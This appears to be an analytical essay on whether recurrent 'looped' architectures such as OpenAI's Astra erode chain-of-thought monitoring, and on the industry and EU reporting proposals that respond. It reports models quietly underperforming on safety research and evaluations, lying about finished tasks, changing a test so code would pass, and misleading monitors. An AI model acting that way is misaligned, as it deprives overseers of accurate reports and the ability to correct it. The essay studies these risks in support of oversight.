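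Korbak also reported that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. A model's architecture normally stays the same during this stage, so the increase must have come from training, but the architecture could still affect how easily training produces it. To describe a sunlit desk while answering a harder question, a model must work out the answer in its activations, and a deeper model can do more computation there. Consistent with this, Korbak found that control and no-CoT capability had risen together over a few generations of models. Many other things also improved over those generations, so the correlation is weak evidence for any particular cause.

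Greater capability alone may not explain the whole decline in monitorability between Sol and Astra. Monitorability fell further than earlier trends suggested, and the decline was concentrated in tests of behaviour that a model might have reason to hide. The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to have reversed, since more training reduced a model's control in OpenAI's earlier experiments. Looping is one possible cause, but so are unintended pressure on the chain of thought and training data with more discussion of how companies monitor their models.

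### OpenAI's study of the causes

OpenAI looked at the causes more systematically in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which it published on 10 November. Pachocki and Korbak are among the authors. They studied how four things affect two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability:

| Factor | Proxy that it can increase |
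|---|---|
| Better pretraining | No-CoT capability |
| Some changes of architecture | No-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | CoT controllability |
| Training on data generated by models | CoT controllability |

The researchers measure the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token in real text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

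where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. A model with lower perplexity predicts text better, and OpenAI found that such models also reason better without a chain of thought.

This finding supports Pachocki's explanation, because OpenAI's pretraining improved a great deal over the relevant period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, another post by Mowshowitz, discusses perplexity figures that OpenAI published for its models. Perplexity fell only a little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suspects that this pattern may partly reflect how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only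 a small amount of test data. The figures are also hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently.

Perplexity doesn't cleanly separate the effects of pretraining and architecture, though, because adding loops to a model with a fixed number of parameters usually helps it predict text, which lowers its perplexity. If Astra's loops did this, some of the improvement that seems to come from better pretraining would really come from the architecture. To isolate the effect of looping, researchers would have to compare looped and ordinary models with the same perplexity and see which reason better without writing out their steps.

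The study also complicates what OpenAI said in September. If some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, they can reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. OpenAI's claim about Astra could still hold if Astra's own changes were too small to matter much. Inc. Russia, a business magazine whose summary of the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, lists architectural decisions and the wish to save computation among the reasons reasoning has become less transparent. It is therefore no longer accurate to call architecture irrelevant, even if it contributed little in Astra's case.

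A simple example shows what it would take to say how much it contributed. Suppose that looping doubled a model's no-CoT time horizon and better pretraining tripled it, so that together they increased it sixfold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, looping would account for

ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 39%

of the increase. This calculation works only if each change has the same effect with or without the other. A better-pretrained model might make better use of its loops, in which case neither cause has a share of its own. Even a reliable figure for no-CoT capability would leave open how much a given increase reduces monitorability.

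For this reason, OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors in some tests. Astra's 60.9% is therefore a reason for concern about what the model might be able to do, not an estimate of how often it would escape detection. The researchers still conclude from both measures that chain-of-thought monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent.

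OpenAI could settle more of the question about Astra than outsiders can. It could train matched looped and ordinary models and run the full set of monitoring tests on both instead of relying on proxies. It could use less compute by running Astra with fewer loops and checking whether the model writes more or becomes easier to monitor, but those results would be harder to interpret because a model trained with a certain number of loops may work badly with fewer.

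### Poor work without a visible decision

Astra has also underperformed on safety research tasks, usually without showing in its written reasoning that it had decided to. This is worrying because companies increasingly want AI systems to help with this research, and a model that quietly did it badly could weaken the safeguards on its successors. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said that Astra can deliberately underperform without being detected, and that it sometimes feels as though it does. OpenAI's tests suggested that the company probably wouldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform.

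The missing decision need not have anything to do with the loops. If Astra decided to do poor work and did not write this down, it must have decided in its activations, where loops give it more computation, but deciding to make less effort takes hardly any reasoning. Guan and colleagues found unrecorded lies about finished tasks in models without any known recurrence, and those lies also took hardly any reasoning.

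Astra may also not have decided to hold back. Training might have given it a habit of doing less on tasks of this kind, much as it gives models a habit of refusing certain requests. The model may also be worse at safety research than its other results suggest, perhaps because this work has fewer clear right answers to train on. There is similar uncertainty about its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that it held back on biology tests because it recognised them, since OpenAI found little progress while one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Differences between the tests could also explain those results.

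To attribute the underperformance to recurrence, researchers would have to show that a non-recurrent model with the same training underperforms less, or more often writes down its decision to underperform. They would also need evidence from Astra's activations that the model represented the better answer and chose not to give it. Without such evidence, the underperformance shows a limit of monitoring written reasoning, which applies to models with or without recurrence.

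## Whether developers should give up readable reasoning for performance

Companies choose how much reasoning their models can do without writing it down, so whether they should allow more is a separate question from whether they will. They have some good reasons to accept a less readable design. The strength of those reasons depends largely on what monitors would lose and how rival companies would respond.

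### The case for accepting a less readable design

A less readable model might be cheaper to run. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that recurrent depth can reduce the computing power a model needs for each prompt, and that many businesses complain about the cost of the best models. But in published comparisons, looped models have at best roughly matched ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation. A company would therefore have to show that its loops save more computation, by shortening the model's written reasoning, than they add.

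Greater capability would be a better reason to give up readable reasoning. If latent reasoning allowed a model to design a drug that no text-based model could, patients would go without that drug if developers chose not to use latent reasoning. No published latent reasoning model has shown an advantage of that kind.

A company might also argue that its less readable model behaves better. Suppose an older model attempts sabotage in ten of every million tasks, and its monitor catches nine of those attempts. A newer model attempts it in two of every million, but its monitor catches one. In both cases, one attempt per million tasks goes uncaught, so if the newer model misbehaved any less often, it would be the safer choice despite the weaker monitor.

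This calculation requires the true rates of misbehaviour, which are hard to measure when models recognise tests. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected a test. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding tool.

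OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so awareness of being tested does not always make models look better than they are. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use. Such tests can therefore help a company rank its models, but they are poor at estimating the exact rates that would justify accepting a weaker monitor.

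The remaining argument is that written reasoning may stop being useful anyway. OpenAI expects it to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, whatever their architecture. It can also mislead a monitor. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra for violations. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when given only the record of actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought.

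OpenAI's system card does not report how many records the comparison behind that result included or explain why the monitor did worse. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute says this made its evaluations less effective, and it warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

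The unreliability of written reasoning is a good argument against depending on it alone, but a weak argument for giving it up. A developer that has written reasoning can withhold it from a monitor that it misleads, try a different monitor, or save it for an investigation. The developer loses all of these options if the model reasons in vectors instead.

### What written reasoning still provides

Monitors that read reasoning have already caught misbehaviour. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes a model that wrote that it would "fudge" a test, then changed the test so that existing code would pass instead of fixing the code. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI already uses such monitoring to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is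 scored.

No other method yet provides the same information as readable reasoning. Even with Anthropic's tool for describing activations in English, an automated auditor usually failed to find a hidden motive. Monitors can also read a model's actions, but they can detect a plan this way only after the model has begun to carry it out. That may be too late if the first step is to delete a database.

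One company's choice also puts pressure on the others, and several experts told Kahn that the precedent worried them more than Astra's own reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards organisation, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. The companies had not agreed to a rule as firm as "redline" suggests.

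### The Frontier Model Forum's preference

The nearest thing to a rule on this trade-off is in *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The brief advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability methods provide similar insight. It considers the harm to monitoring a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning, but not a reason to ban it.

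The brief also recommends that developers publish monitorability scores and use them in decisions about algorithms, data and architecture. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the position paper, Korbak (2025) says that measuring monitorability and acting on the results have no significant downsides, while he thinks most other policies in this area involve complicated trade-offs.

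The brief gives little guidance on the difficult cases, where an opaque design offers a large gain. All else is rarely equal, because a company considers such a design only if it expects some advantage from it. The Forum also allows other considerations to override its recommendations. Its example is process supervision, which trains a model on the individual steps of its reasoning and might improve safety even if it made those steps a less reliable guide to the model's decisions.

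The brief does not specify how many unwritten steps in a row are too many. A model with twice GPT-4's depth still needs text for problems that are long enough, so OpenAI could claim that Astra meets the recommendation. A critic could reply that Astra needs text for fewer problems than it would without loops, and settling the disagreement would require a measurement.

### Redwood Research's proposal

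Redwood Research asks companies for such measurements in its three-part *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release.

Companies would first work with outside evaluators to publish independently verified reports of opaque serial depth. Each report would give the approximate depth of the deepest model in significant use and of models widely used inside the company. Companies would also publish how they calculate depth and apply the same method to open-weight models, so outsiders could compare results. Because agents can share information without adding much depth, companies should also disclose whether their agents exchange vectors, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of each other's key-value caches.

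Reporting depth has the advantage of treating looped and ordinary models alike. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that Anthropic could have built an ordinary transformer with 180 layers without anyone outside the company knowing. A depth report would reveal such a model, which a rule against loops would not cover.

Companies could also report a model's capability without written reasoning (no-CoT capability), alongside depth or instead of it. Redwood Research suggests measuring this with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Testers would first fine-tune the models to get their best performance. The company would then compare how much a new method raises the no-CoT score with how much it raises the overall score. Suppose the no-CoT score has historically risen by one point for every two points of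 overall progress. If a new architecture adds two points overall but four without written reasoning, the no-CoT score has risen four times as much as expected from the trend.

In the second part, companies would regularly share evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months and possibly also whenever a new method produced a much deeper model. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public.

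In the third part, each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture does not reduce monitorability, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The company would also disclose roughly how much it invests in these architectures, for example as a share of its research computing and staff. People could then debate the policy before the company had a finished product to defend.

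The proposal applies to any general-purpose model, internal or released, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood Research includes research prototypes because public understanding would otherwise fall behind research on new architectures, and because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product around it.

These reports would reveal some trade secrets, which Redwood Research accepts because the public could then see how companies make these decisions. It tries to limit what they reveal by allowing redactions and rough figures. Evaluators would not need to see the architecture, since they could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. But even a rough figure could help a competitor. If a company's models suddenly doubled in depth without becoming slower to train, rivals might guess that it had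 started using loops.

The proposal doesn't limit how deep a model may be. A company could comply by publishing a very high figure and a policy of always choosing performance, though the public would at least know what it had chosen.

### What the EU code asks companies to report

The EU already has a formal reporting system for the most capable models. The Safety and Security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to developers whose models pose systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm). In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

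Signatories to the code must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model reaches the market. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) says the report covers evaluations, safety measures and the findings of external evaluators, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Korbak and colleagues had asked for published monitorability results, and TNW concludes that the code turns this request into a formal filing.

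That conclusion seems too strong. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the safety measures a company can use, along with filtering training data and releasing a model in stages. A company that relied on chain-of-thought monitoring to make a risk acceptable would presumably have to describe it and report relevant tests, but one that relied on other measures would have no obvious duty under these provisions to measure monitorability. The provisions do not require either company to report a depth figure.

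Under the code, risk assessments should also consider the system architecture, other software and computing resources available when the model runs, as far as companies can reasonably foresee them. "System architecture" seems to mean the product around the model, not the model's layers. Computing resources may matter more, because a looped model could run more loops after its release than it did in testing. A cautious company would test the model at the highest number of loops it might use.

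The random samples would also become less useful if models stopped reasoning in text, because a regulator might see a question and its answer but none of the reasoning in between. The report goes to the AI Office, so other companies and the public don't automatically learn what a developer has built.

### What the leading companies have put in writing

After the news about Astra, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI cares deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring. Kahn quotes him calling work to strengthen it "a core goal of our current research program", and says he promised more details of Astra's architecture. In its November study, OpenAI describes monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. OpenAI commits to caring about monitorability in these statements, but it doesn't set a maximum depth in any of them or say how much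 performance it would give up to preserve monitorability.

Anthropic has pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such access could let outsiders check a model's depth, but the pledge doesn't cover architecture. By signing the 2025 position paper, researchers from both companies and Google DeepMind asked developers to report monitorability and consider it in decisions about training and release. But their signatures don't bind their employers, and the Forum's brief allows companies to weigh its recommendations against other aims.

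The companies' reporting is also uneven. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the written reasoning helps them. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none reported all four, but each indicator was reported by at least one company. This makes it hard for a company to claim that any indicator is too difficult or too sensitive to publish.

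Google DeepMind has published depth figures for the open Gemma models. OpenAI has given only the ratio of Astra's depth to GPT-4's. Outsiders cannot calculate a depth for Claude or Gemini 2.5 because their developers have not published the layer details.

### Whether restraint could last

How long companies keep their models' reasoning readable will depend on what it costs them. Delaney and colleagues compare the developer's cost of keeping a model monitorable with the benefit to society. Suppose that readable reasoning costs a company $1 billion a year and prevents $5 billion of expected harm, of which the company would bear only $500 million. Society as a whole gains $4 billion, but the company loses $500 million. A voluntary agreement might survive if the cost were lower than the company's share of the harm. At these figures, the company would need another incentive, such as a law that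 made it liable for more of the damage.

Better training could reduce that cost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought C for containing information about the model's output Y. They measure this by mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is an observer's uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If reading the reasoning reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 0.5, the mutual information is 1.5 bits. The method does not need a monitor during training, so the model does not directly learn to satisfy one.

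The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example after training to make it shorter or to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. A company might therefore be able to use it to repair some of the damage from training without giving up a better model. However, reasoning can predict an answer well without revealing the motive behind it. The method also trains the chain of thought for a purpose other than better answers, which the Forum generally advises against. And a model still doesn't need to write down what it can already work out in its activations.

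Competitors also have to believe that others are holding back. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess parts of its safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will test, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not unfavourable findings. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour.

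This is more outside scrutiny than a system card provides, but Mowshowitz notes that the four groups get far less access than employees have, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. If OpenAI promised to limit the depth of its models, these agreements would not establish whether it had done so. Redwood Research's plan to interview employees would partly help if the employees felt free to speak. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. He thinks the dismissals could discourage others, whether or not they were justified.

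Outsiders can test a released model's no-CoT capability without the developer's help, but they cannot test internal prototypes this way. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments to build the means of verification before they need to enforce any rule.

If one company gave up readable reasoning and gained only a small advantage, its rivals could wait rather than follow. But if companies keep their designs secret, one might switch because it wrongly believes a rival already has. Pachocki seemed to have something similar in mind when he warned, in a post that TNW quotes, against "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". A verified figure for Astra's depth would have addressed that confusion better than an undefined ratio.

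In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki has since proposed that companies slow down together by adopting common limits on development, which none would cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The limits would depend partly on log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that began to produce important results in mathematics, so the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, a typical probability of about 50%.

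Such a limit could help preserve written reasoning, because models with lower perplexity can do more without it. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki measured perplexity on OpenAI's internal code, and that Microsoft's head of AI objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. It adds that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. A perplexity limit would also miss some of the changes that matter most for readable reasoning, since a company could stay within it and still add recurrence after pretraining.

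If companies give up readable reasoning for performance, people will need other ways to monitor the resulting systems. Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside researchers start developing these methods for new architectures now. The researchers would need models to study, but the companies most likely to build capable latent reasoners have commercial reasons to keep them private.
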